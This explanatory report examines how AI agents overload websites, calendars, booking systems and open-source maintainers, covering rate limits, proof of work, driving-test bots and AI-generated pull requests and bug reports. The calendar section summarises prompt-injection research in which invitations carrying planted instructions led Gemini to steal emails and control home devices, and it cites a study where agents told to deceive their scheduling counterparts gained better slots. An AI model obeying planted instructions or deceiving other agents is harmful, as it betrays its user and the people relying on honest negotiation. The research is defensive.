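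Many requests don't break any rule. Wikimedia wants people to reuse its content and provides public APIs for that purpose, so an agent could respect every site's prohibitions and still help overload Wikidata. For services like this, limiting the volume of requests matters more than getting agents to obey prohibitions.

It may be easier to improve the conduct of agents than of people, because one company's decision can change how a service with millions of users behaves. In October 2026, partway through the study by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's service began fetching a fresh copy of any test page that carried an instruction not to store it, and nobody had to explain the custom to individual users. However, website owners can only ask for such changes, and an operator who dislikes a restriction can switch to another model.

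### Rate limits and separate addresses

Most rate limits use a method called the token bucket. The server keeps an imaginary bucket of tokens for each client. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. As Glean's *Rate limiting* explains, tokens refill continuously at a set rate, up to the bucket's capacity. The refill rate limits a client's long-term use, while the capacity limits how many requests it can send at once.

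If a rate limiter gives each client one token a second, up to a maximum of ten, and each request uses one token, a client that has been idle can send ten requests at once and then one a second. It can therefore make at most 70 requests in the first minute and 86,410 in a day. This suits people well, because a browser may request several files at once to display a page and then nothing while the person reads.

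Suppose a website limits requests with a separate token bucket for each internet address, and 5,000 agents arrive from 5,000 addresses. If each agent sends one request a second, which its limit allows, together they send 5,000 a second, or 432 million a day. If each bucket holds enough tokens for 10 requests and starts full, the agents can also send 50,000 requests at once without any of them exceeding its limit.

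A stricter limit for each address doesn't solve the problem. To hold all 5,000 agents to a combined 86,400 requests a day, the number one client could make, the website would have to limit each address to about 17. A person looking for a train could use those up in a few minutes, and everyone in an office that shares an address would have to split them.

xAI's fetcher comes close to this example in practice. In the logs of *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, it made 8,286 requests from 7,774 different addresses, or about 1.07 requests per address. A limit of ten requests at once would almost never have affected it. The fetcher also presented itself as an ordinary web browser. When the researchers checked 100 of its requests by hand, 62 came from internet or phone companies and only 38 from hosting providers, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them.

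A website could instead apply one shared rate limit to all visitors, which would protect the server but not the people using it. Suppose the site can answer 500 requests a second and receives 5,000 from agents and two from people. If it accepts requests at random, each person's request has about a 90% chance of being rejected.

A site can also limit requests separately for each account. Instructure's *Call Throttling* describes how the education company's API does this to stop one client from slowing the service for the rest. This approach fails if one operator can easily get many accounts, which is the problem Douceur identified. It also means giving up anonymous access, which most public websites offer. Signed identities for agents would also let sites count operators, but they shut out some people too.

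Limits can also account for how much work each request takes. If a 20-second query uses 20 tokens of a client's allowance, the client can't overload the database with a few very demanding queries. But the limit still has to apply to the right clients. The built-in limit that rejected Wikidata's own updates in May was a token bucket, and Wikimedia's engineers decided afterwards that their update software should be exempt.

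### Charging visitors in computing time

If every request requires a payment or some computation, 5,000 agents spend 5,000 times as much money or computing time as one, whatever names or addresses they use. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computation for email in 1992, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that depended on the message and its recipient. The idea later became known as proof of work.

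The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve but easy to check. One of Dwork and Naor's examples is finding a square root modulo a large prime number, where only the remainder after division by the prime counts. Finding the root takes many multiplications, but the recipient can check it with one. Someone who writes to 20 people would barely notice the delay, while a spammer with millions of recipients would need a lot of computing time. Dwork and Naor also described puzzles with a secret shortcut, which an authority could use to let approved bulk senders avoid the work.

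Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no level of puzzle difficulty would stop spammers without also blocking some legitimate senders. They estimated how hard the puzzles would need to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard they would need to be if spammers used other people's infected computers, and got similar answers. They then found from a large internet provider's records that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual mail.

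The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign would have earned about $4 per million emails. If an hour on one processor costs 5 cents, making the sender's computer solve a 0.3-second puzzle for each email would cost slightly more than the email earned. That would stop a spammer who paid for computing, but Storm ran on hijacked computers. To limit a spammer with a million such computers to a billion emails a day, or 1,000 per computer, each puzzle would have to take about 86 seconds. An honest newsletter with 20,000 subscribers would then need 20 computers working all day to send one issue.

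Websites have since revived the idea to deal with AI crawlers. The programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free tool, in January 2025 after an AI crawler overloaded Iaso's server. Anubis gives each new visitor's browser a puzzle to solve before it can reach the website. The browser tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that begins with a certain number of zeros. The visitor can then use the site, typically for a week, without solving another puzzle.

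With four zeros in hexadecimal notation, which has 16 digits, this takes an average of 65,536 attempts. A computer that makes two million attempts a second needs about a thirtieth of a second. If each of the 5,000 agents solves one such puzzle a week, together they use less than three minutes of computing time and can then send billions of requests. A one-second puzzle for every request would deter them more. At 5 cents per hour of computing time, 432 million requests would cost the operators $6,000 a day, or $1.20 per agent. But people would also have to wait for every page, and longer on an old phone. An operator who already pays for a language model to read each page may not mind the extra cost.

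Anubis still blocks fetchers that don't run scripts, however easy its puzzle is, because visitors have to run a script to solve it. Chen and colleagues found no sign that any of the fetchers they tested ran the scripts on a page. This protection will last only until developers decide that the blocked pages are worth the effort of running scripts, and agents that control a real browser can already run them. Anubis also blocks people who turn scripts off for privacy or security.

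### Charging money

Payment has an advantage over puzzles because the website earns money for handling requests. At a hundredth of a cent per request, 432 million requests a day would cost $43,200, while someone who read 50 pages would owe half a cent. Collecting that half cent would cost more than it brought in, so in practice a website would charge only automated visitors.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of pay per crawl, a system that lets website owners set a price for crawlers. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives the price instead of the page. If it accepts, Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner. The startup TollBit offers a similar service. Cloudflare did not announce at launch how many AI companies had agreed to pay, so the launch was better evidence of publishers' interest than of buyers'. Negotiated contracts have better-known customers.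 Google, for example, signed up in 2022 for Wikimedia Enterprise, a high-volume service that Wikimedia sells to companies, although the same content is available free. Large companies will evidently pay for reliable access, but thousands of small operators may not.

Charging for each crawl also leaves out much of what publishers want to be paid for. OpenAI's service kept a page for about 30 minutes and reused it for other customers. If it keeps one shared copy, it needs to fetch a popular page at most 48 times a day. At one cent per fetch, the publisher earns up to 48 cents a day from OpenAI, whether ten people or a million read answers based on the page. This is fair to a website that only wants to cover its server costs, since answers from the stored copy add nothing to them, but a newspaper that has lost those million readers will not think it fair.

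A website can charge only the crawlers it recognises. A crawler that looks like a browser and changes its IP address for almost every request gets the page free, so only the companies that identify their agents honestly pay. Charging therefore gives companies a reason to disguise their agents, unless websites can also detect and block the disguised ones.

### Who closes their pages to AI

Many publishers refuse AI crawlers, at least in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news websites with 710 that an independent rating organisation considered sources of misinformation. Among those with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the news websites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation websites. The share of news websites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

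The news websites' files also named more AI crawlers, an average of 15.5 against fewer than one for the misinformation websites. This may be partly because popular websites are likely to have more money and staff for managing access. A publisher that sells its reporting also has more to lose from free copying than one that mainly wants to spread a message.

These choices affect what a rule-abiding crawler can read. In the study, 3,179 news websites and 493 misinformation websites had valid files, so 13% were misinformation websites. A crawler barred by every restrictive website could read only about 1,271 news websites and 448 misinformation websites, which would raise the misinformation share to 26%. That is an upper estimate, because many websites bar some crawlers and admit others. AI services also don't choose websites at random, and their developers can buy access to news or filter out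 unreliable sources.

Some websites refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of the news websites and 9.8% of the misinformation websites blocked two crawler names associated with Anthropic. These blocks relied entirely on the name the visitor gave, so they would stop an honest crawler but not one that called itself a browser.

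## What happens to shared calendars and booking systems?

A meeting may take up an hour of the calendar owner's day, and a booked slot is unavailable to anyone else. Calendars and booking systems can therefore fill up with far fewer requests than it takes to overload a website. They have mostly relied on people asking only for the time they need.

### How invitations get onto a calendar

When someone organises a meeting, their calendar program usually emails each guest a file in a standard format called iCalendar. The file contains the event's title, time, place, guest list and a unique identifier. The guest's program can add the event to their calendar immediately, marked as unanswered. If the organiser later moves the meeting, their program sends a new file with the same identifier, and the guest's calendar updates the entry.

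When a calendar adds an event before the guest answers, someone who hasn't opened the email can still see that a colleague wants to meet at three o'clock and avoid promising that hour to anyone else. For years, Google Calendar normally added emailed invitations from anyone this way, according to Engadget's *Google Calendar has a new feature meant to weed out spam invites*. Spammers could therefore put advertisements on strangers' calendars. A calendar may also show a reminder before each event, so one spam invitation can interrupt its recipient twice.

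In December 2021, Google (2021) offered an option to add events only after the calendar's owner replied, but left it off by default. That option stops spam, but the owner has to deal with every invitation by hand. A compromise followed in July 2022, about three years after Google had promised a fix. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* now lists three settings:

- *From everyone.* The calendar adds all invitations automatically.
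- *Only if the sender is known.* It adds invitations from the owner's contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the owner has interacted with before. Other invitations arrive by email, and the calendar adds them only if the owner accepts.
- *When I respond to the invitation in email.* It adds nothing until the owner answers.

Google's help page doesn't identify the default setting for calendar invitations. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes the known-sender setting as the default. Figueiredo, in *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations*, says it is the default only for some users. Either way, many calendars no longer treat invitations from strangers as trusted by default.

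This also affects invitations from honest strangers. Someone who books a first appointment through Calendly may have to confirm it by email before it appears on their calendar, and could miss it if they overlook the email. Google also warns that the setting might reveal to senders that they aren't in the owner's contacts.

The known-sender setting may work less well against agents, because it limits who can add events but not how many they add. A colleague might send five invitations a week by hand. If her agent sends 50 from her account, the calendar will add them all. Answering one question from an unfamiliar agent may also make that agent a known sender.

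### When an assistant reads the invitation

A fake meeting invitation used to do little harm unless a person believed it. But an AI assistant that answers questions about its user's day also reads the titles of her meetings. If it has permission to send email for her or control devices in her home, it can act on a stranger's invitation.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested prompt injection on Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They wrote instructions into calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and Gemini followed them when the user later asked about her meetings, messages or files. Using only their own accounts, they demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's website, its mobile app and Google Assistant. Some attacks deleted meetings or stole emails, while others opened a window in the user's home, turned on the boiler or streamed video of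 the user through Zoom.

The researchers rated each threat by combining its likelihood with its worst financial, operational, physical or privacy effect. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. Suppose an attack works at any time and requires a laptop, no special skill, less than a day's preparation, the victim's email address and an ordinary question from the victim. It scores 3 on four factors and 2 on the other two, and the average of 2.67 counts as "very likely". The risk is medium if the attack deletes a meeting that the victim can easily reschedule, and very high if it opens a window through which a burglar could enter.

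Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They reported the problems to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. The researchers estimated that such defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, but the attacks worked on products that people were using. Google's statement nevertheless called the techniques "theoretical".

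*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks the video attack into steps. The invitation first put the instructions into Gemini's working memory, then got Gemini to take on a new role. Gemini did nothing more until the user typed an ordinary phrase, then opened the video call. A delay like this makes it harder for the victim to connect the call with the invitation. The paper is a later analysis of the 2025 attack, so it is not evidence that Google's fixes have failed.

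An assistant that can act raises d, the harm from a bad contribution in the break-even model. Suppose checking an invitation takes five seconds and removing a bad one takes 20. Adding invitations unchecked is best if fewer than 25% are bad. If one bad invitation in 1,000 leads the assistant to do harm equal to ten hours of the owner's time, the average harm per bad invitation rises to about 56 seconds and the threshold falls to about 9%.

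Keeping strangers' invitations off the calendar solves only part of this problem, because the invitations still arrive by email and the assistant may read them there. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions works even if a malicious invitation gets through. It may also require fewer checks than screening every invitation, since most people receive invitations far more often than they ask an assistant to open a window. But if the assistant asks too often, the user may start to approve requests without reading them.

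### Agents that schedule meetings with each other

When two people both have assistants, the assistants can arrange a meeting between themselves. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with groups of five agents, each managing a 16-slot calendar that the others couldn't see. Each group had to schedule five meetings, one after another, with three agents in each. Those three exchanged messages, moved other commitments if necessary, and separately entered the meeting on their own calendars. A meeting counted as scheduled only if all three chose the same slot and any earlier meetings still matched across calendars.

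Every task had a solution, but the seven models scheduled only 77% to 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and on whether some commitments were harder to move than others. The calendars were fairly full, so agents might do better for people with more free time. But a failed meeting can waste the time of everyone who believed it was scheduled.

Agents also had to decide how much to reveal about their users' calendars. Zou and colleagues warn that if an agent reveals too little, the others may lack the information they need to share the inconvenience fairly. When commitments differed in importance, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little and caused the most avoidable disruption. But revealing less doesn't always lead to worse schedules. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less than GPT-5.4 Mini and caused the least disruption in the meetings it managed to schedule.

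The agents described above were trying to cooperate, but *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents instructed to deceive their counterparts got better meeting slots for their users. A claim such as "she is only free on Tuesday" is hard to check without seeing her calendar.

There is little evidence on agents that schedule meetings with each other, and it comes from simulations. In the scheduling task in *MASBench* (2026), for example, agents with private calendars negotiate in a shared conversation. These simulations test whether a small group can agree on a time. A calendar that thousands of strangers' agents can reach has a different problem, because the agents may request more time than its owner has.

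### How extra holds use up free slots

Suppose a clinic has 40 open appointments and 30 people want one each. If each person holds one, everyone gets an appointment and ten remain.

Now suppose each person has an agent that holds three slots so that its user can choose among them later. Together the agents try to hold 90 slots, but there are only 40. The first 13 agents take 39, the next gets the last one, and the other 16 find nothing available. More than half the people are left without a slot, although the clinic has room for all of them.

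No agent in this example lies or breaks a rule. Holding three slots benefits the user but inconveniences people who book later, much as in Hardin's pasture. Someone booking by hand could also hold three slots, but would have to fill in three forms and remember to cancel two of the bookings. An agent can do this with almost no effort for every appointment its user might want.

A short time limit on holds would help. If holds expire after 15 minutes unless the user confirms, the first 13 people each keep one slot and release two. That frees 26 slots, enough for the 16 people who missed out. But some of those people may already have gone elsewhere, and an agent can place a new hold as soon as an old one expires. A limit of one hold per person works better if the clinic can tell people apart. If it only counts accounts, an agent can get around the limit by opening three.

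Agents that find no slots may also keep checking for cancellations. If the 16 unsuccessful agents each check once a minute, they send 23,040 requests a day to a clinic with 40 appointments.

### Britain's driving tests

Britain's driving-test booking service had both problems on a national scale, though with ordinary bots, not AI agents. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the tests in England, Scotland and Wales. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) explains how other people profited from the agency's booking system, which was almost 18 years old.

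DVSA allowed only one booking at a time for each learner's licence number, similar to the clinic's limit of one hold per person. Licence numbers are much harder to get than email addresses, but DVSA didn't check that the person booking was the licence holder. Instructors and driving schools could also book for many learners at once and swap slots between them so that the pupils who were most ready could go first.

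Resellers used these features to make money. They booked slots under learners' licence numbers, sometimes without the learners' knowledge, and looked for buyers. A buyer booked any available test, and the reseller swapped it for the better slot. Resellers used bots to find and book slots shortly after DVSA released them. Other businesses ran cancellation checkers, bots that searched for newly freed slots and alerted paying customers.

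A weekday driving test costs £62, but some learners paid as much as £500 for one. About 31% of the people who answered a question in DVSA's call for evidence had used a reseller, though people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The number of tests swapped between learners rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024.

Traffic through DVSA's bot protection rose from about 10 million requests a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later. DVSA conducts roughly 5,000 tests a day, so by then it was receiving about 10,000 requests for each one. Bot developers overcame one important countermeasure within a day.

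DVSA also relied on default trust. According to the National Audit Office, it assumed all business accounts were legitimate and investigated only when it saw or heard of wrongdoing. It closed 880 accounts between January and September 2025, but about 11,600 were still active, and DVSA did not know how many of them were profiting from the system.

Bots made the shortage of driving tests worse for people without them, but they didn't start it. DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests. The number of people passing the theory test, which is required before the driving test, rose by 43% between 2019–20 and 2024–25. DVSA also struggled to hire and keep examiners. Its average waiting time grew from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. DVSA counts the wait until the first week in which at least 10% of slots are still free, so the figure measures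 how full the system is, not how long a typical learner waits.

Many learners also booked slots they didn't really want. Some booked before they had started lessons. Others booked a test anywhere in the country and planned to move it closer to home later, blocking the slot for local people in the meantime. Learners with tests booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, compared with 13 kilometres at West Wickham in London, although some may have been students living near the test centre. This made it hard for DVSA to know how many tests people needed and where.

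### What the new rules changed

The government tightened the rules in stages during 2026, as *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* sets out.

| | Old rule | New rule | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a booking | Up to six | Two | 31 March |
| Who may book and manage a test | Learner or instructor | Learner only | 12 May |
| Unofficial services that search for slots | Allowed | Banned | 12 May |
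| Where a learner may move a test | Any test centre | The three nearest centres | 9 June |

A learner who has used both changes can cancel and book again, which resets the limit, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026). But this means giving up a slot, so few learners will want to do it while slots are scarce.

DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reports what happened over the first four months.

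| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments still available | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| First week with at least 10% of slots free | 22.1 weeks away | 20.7 weeks away |
| Median time from booking to test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

More slots were available, but the median learner waited longer. DVSA had expected this, because it had closed down unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. If that explanation is right, the cancellation checkers had been helping their customers by matching them with slots other people had given up. The median wait has since fallen slightly, to 10.3 weeks for tests taken in October, according to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*.

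The new rules explain only part of the extra availability. By July, DVSA had 157 more full-time equivalent examiners than a year earlier, and it conducted a record 197,295 tests that month, about 15% more than in July 2025. The AA's *Changes to driving test booking system May 2026* (2026) quotes the organisation's view that the rules were a step forward but "unlikely to be the silver bullet", and that DVSA needed to recruit and keep more examiners.

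Several instructors complained in comments on DVSA's post that they could no longer see which tests were available, which made it hard to advise pupils. They suggested letting instructors view slots without booking them, but the agency said it had no current plans to allow this.

Learners still have a reason to want automated help. Most test centres have no waiting list, and DVSA can't notify people when an earlier slot becomes free, so learners have to keep checking. The booking rules don't mention AI agents, but an agent that scans for appointments does the same thing as the banned services. If 100,000 learners each had an agent that checked once a minute, those agents would send 144 million requests a day. DVSA's booking site received just over 94 million on its busiest day in September 2025.

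DVSA plans to replace the booking system between 2026 and 2030. The National Audit Office reports that learners will be able to say when and where they want a test, and the system will offer them suitable slots. It will also check learners' identities. If the clinic used a similar system, each of the 30 agents could name three acceptable times without holding any of those times, and would not need to keep checking. Some people might still not get a time they wanted if too many asked for the same few hours.

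## What happens to projects that must review whatever anyone sends?

Open source projects have rarely trusted strangers' code by default. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, normally reads it first. Agents therefore threaten these projects mainly through the volume of code they submit. Maintainers can run out of time to read it, much as Britain's driving-test agency ran out of test slots.

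### Why effort used to filter contributions

Many projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which shows the maintainers every added or deleted line. Automated tests usually run first. A maintainer then has to judge whether the change works, whether it fits the rest of the design, and whether the maintainers are willing to look after it for years. The maintainer may ask for corrections before merging the pull request into the project or closing it.

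Writing a plausible change used to take patience and some knowledge of the project, so most people who got that far had something useful to offer. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites research showing that projects merged about 85% of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. For the break-even model, this means that at most about 15% of contributions were bad, since some of the rejected ones were probably reasonable ideas that the project didn't want.

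A newcomer's mistakes also used to help maintainers teach. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who could see from people's code what had confused them. AI-written code hides this, so the mentor no longer knows what to explain.

### How fast pull requests have grown

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Much of the increase is recent. GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report gave a monthly average of 43.2 million for 2025.

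EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures that GitHub published with its 2026 *Octoverse*. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. The total therefore rose from roughly 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September, and agents' drafts made up more than half of the increase.

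The figures cover all of GitHub, where colleagues review each other's code and many people merge their own, so most of this work doesn't come from strangers. A somewhat closer measure of strangers' work is the number of changes and pull requests that developers send to public projects in other countries. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that this number rose by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That is the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020, but far slower than the growth in agents' drafts.

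### How much of it is slop?

Developers use "AI slop" for low-quality, low-value work made with AI. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories (where projects store their code) for pull requests that maintainers had marked this way. They looked for labels and titles containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", then removed 173 false matches by hand, which left 1,786 pull requests.

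| When the pull requests were opened | Number marked as slop |
|---|---|
| July 2024 to August 2025 | At most 5 in most months |
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| November and December 2025 | 36 in total |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| June 2026 | 327 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

Maintainers merged only 11 of the submissions and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The typical submission changed two files, the same as in the older research, so maintainers could not have identified them by size. Only about 14% of the contributors said at the outset that they had used AI.

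All 1,786 were in 76 of the 10,000 repositories. The transformers project, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a toolkit for writing command-line programs, had 291, which together made up 42% of the total. Half of the 76 had fewer than five.

The search method explains part of this pattern. It misses bad pull requests that maintainers close without calling them slop, so Raskin and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They also suggest that the rise during 2025 may partly reflect wider use of the word.

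The two projects with the highest counts, transformers and click, may not have received the most slop. Maintainers gave no reason for marking 439 of the pull requests, and 339 of those were in these two projects. This suggests that their maintainers mark bad submissions quickly and routinely. A project that received just as many but marked only one in ten would look almost unaffected.

Comparison with data from Afroz and colleagues suggests the undercount is large. The 294 widely used repositories they studied together received an average of about 34,000 pull requests a month. If 5% of those were slop, that would be 1,700 a month, about five times the peak that Raskin and colleagues found in 10,000 repositories.

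Maintainers and contributors give much higher estimates. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 of them, who estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three. But that category includes good code written by AI, and people who feel overwhelmed may have been more likely to respond.

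Large projects in the survey also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers worried most about burnout. Slop is therefore probably concentrated in well-known projects, but in far more than 76 of them.

### More from regulars, worse from strangers

Afroz and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how many pull requests their 294 repositories would have received in 2025 if the pattern of 2023 and 2024 had continued. The actual number was 6.8% higher, or about 520 extra pull requests a week across all the repositories. That is fewer than two per repository, which seems too few to amount to the denial-of-service attack in the paper's title.

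People who contributed to the same project more than once sent all but about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests. At one project, Kibana, weekly pull requests rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase about a third as large as the total excess. The software company Elastic runs Kibana, so its employees may have sent many of those pull requests.

The quality of one-time contributors' pull requests changed more than their number. The share that projects merged was 18% lower than the model predicted, about 41% instead of 50%. For repeat contributors, the share was only about 3% lower than predicted.

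The study has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Its data also end in December 2025, before most of the growth in agents' drafts. Still, the results suggest that reviewing a stranger's pull request had become a worse use of a maintainer's time even before the surge of 2026.

If a quarter to a third of pull requests are bad, checking everything is still worthwhile under the numbers used earlier for the break-even model. The harder problem is finding enough people to do it. Three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet submissions. People who use AI estimated that it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts their review time by more than 40%. If they are right, AI speeds up reviewing about as much as writing, or slightly less, so it won't clear the queue on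 its own.

### curl and the worthless reports

Projects also receive reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. People normally send these privately so that maintainers can fix the problem before attackers hear of it. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). If each report takes two to eight hours, as he suggested it might, 100 reports would take one person five to 20 weeks of full-time work.

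The best-documented case is curl, a program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. For six years curl had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. According to Afroz and colleagues, AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid submissions from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. At two hours per report, the review time per real vulnerability rose from 12 hours to between 40 and 60.

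Some of these reports were entirely made up. Slides from Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. A maintainer had to investigate to find this out.

Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. He also moved curl's reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. He soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026). When curl returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty, the worthless reports did not come back. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% to 16%, about its level before the flood, although nearly every report showed signs of AI.

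AI models had also improved, so the end of the payments may not be why the reports got better. People from dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in a poll that Stenberg ran, and ending one project's bounty can't explain better reports at the others.

### Valid reports that arrive too fast

The volume kept growing. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written after curl's developers met in May, Stenberg reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026, he reported about ten a day over a weekend that month and the days that followed, which would mean 20 hours of work a day even at two hours each.

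Valid reports can create more work than worthless ones. Maintainers can close an invented report once they recognize it, but for a real one they have to judge how serious the problem is, write a fix, work out when the bug entered the code and publish an explanation. They also receive duplicates, because different people run similar AI tools on the same code.

People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most are accurate, though much too long, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. In the break-even model, a community gets zero if it closes to strangers. Refusing vulnerability reports is worse than zero, because the vulnerabilities remain and attackers can use the same AI tools to find them.

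The curl project also cannot simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities receive public identifiers through the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme. The programme has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to issue an identifier for a genuine vulnerability, someone else can issue it.

An email that curl received on 5 November shows how much work a fairly accurate source can create. The project had signed up for a free service in which Anthropic scans open source code, and the email listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

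| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, and 11 of those bugs were still waiting to be fixed two weeks later. Many were problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

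To cope, the project is now stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, especially where the problem arises only from a combination of options that nobody would use. Since 26 October it has also asked people to report problems of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness. In his email of 14 November 2026, he wrote that more than 50 public reports had arrived and 18 vulnerabilities were awaiting publication with the next release.

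GitHub instead limits the private reports that projects receive through its own system. Since October, it has restricted how many new reports one account can file in a day, both to a single project and across the site (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*). It hasn't published the limits. Maintainers can also cap the total number of reports their project accepts each day and exempt people they trust.

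These limits reduce volume without regard to quality, so they delay valid reports as well as worthless ones, and delaying a valid report does more harm. If a project accepts five reports a day and 20 arrive in random order, one of them about a critical vulnerability, there is a 75% chance that the critical one has to wait. Someone with several accounts could also deliberately fill the daily limit to keep other people's reports out.

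### Closing or capping pull requests

In February 2026, GitHub gave maintainers the option to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people who have permission to change the project's code. Before that, maintainers could only impose temporary limits.

Either setting stops all pull requests from strangers, including the good ones. Under the earlier numbers, that is worthwhile only if more than 60% of contributions are bad. But if reviewers run out of time and more than 20% of contributions are bad, the project should refuse whatever they can't check. The survey's estimates are above 20%, so a project short of review time should review as much as it can and limit the rest.

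In June, GitHub introduced a cap that does roughly this. Maintainers choose how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and anyone at the cap must withdraw one or wait for a decision on one before opening another. Pull requests opened by someone's agent count towards that person's cap. Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust, and since August an organisation can set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*.

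A cap on open pull requests adjusts to the maintainers' pace, unlike an ordinary rate limit. If each contributor may have two pull requests open and the maintainers take ten days to close each one, a contributor can send at most one every five days on average. If the maintainers take six hours, the same contributor can send up to eight a day.

Projects that limit how many pull requests each user can have open have chosen very different caps. GRASS, which makes mapping software, allowed 20 per user to avoid bothering its regular collaborators, as Choinière (2026) explained in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. In October, curl lowered its cap to two after a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests. Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes their agents had written, and he wanted each pull request finished properly before its author sent more.

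GitHub quotes maintainers who like the feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said it had "helped us want to review pull requests again", and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew said it let the project keep accepting outside work at a manageable level. GitHub chose these endorsements for an announcement, and they include no measurements of queues or waiting times.

The slop that Raskin and colleagues counted suggests that caps would still let much of it through. Its 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one. At click, 256 accounts sent 291 pull requests, so even a lifetime limit of one per account would have let 256 through. At transformers, the same limit would have let through 298 of 454. Caps work better against a few prolific contributors, such as the Homebrew users who, according to McQuaid, sent many nearly identical pull requests. GitHub acknowledges that its cap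 doesn't stop someone from sending a few pull requests to each of hundreds of projects, and is considering controls for that.

### Refusing outside code

Some projects no longer accept strangers' code. The timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great* records that tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing every outside pull request around the time curl ended its bounty. Flue, a toolkit for building agents, also closes them, but turns each one into a bug report or a discussion. MacManus (2026) says in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue's creator, Fred Schott, treats these as leads to follow up.

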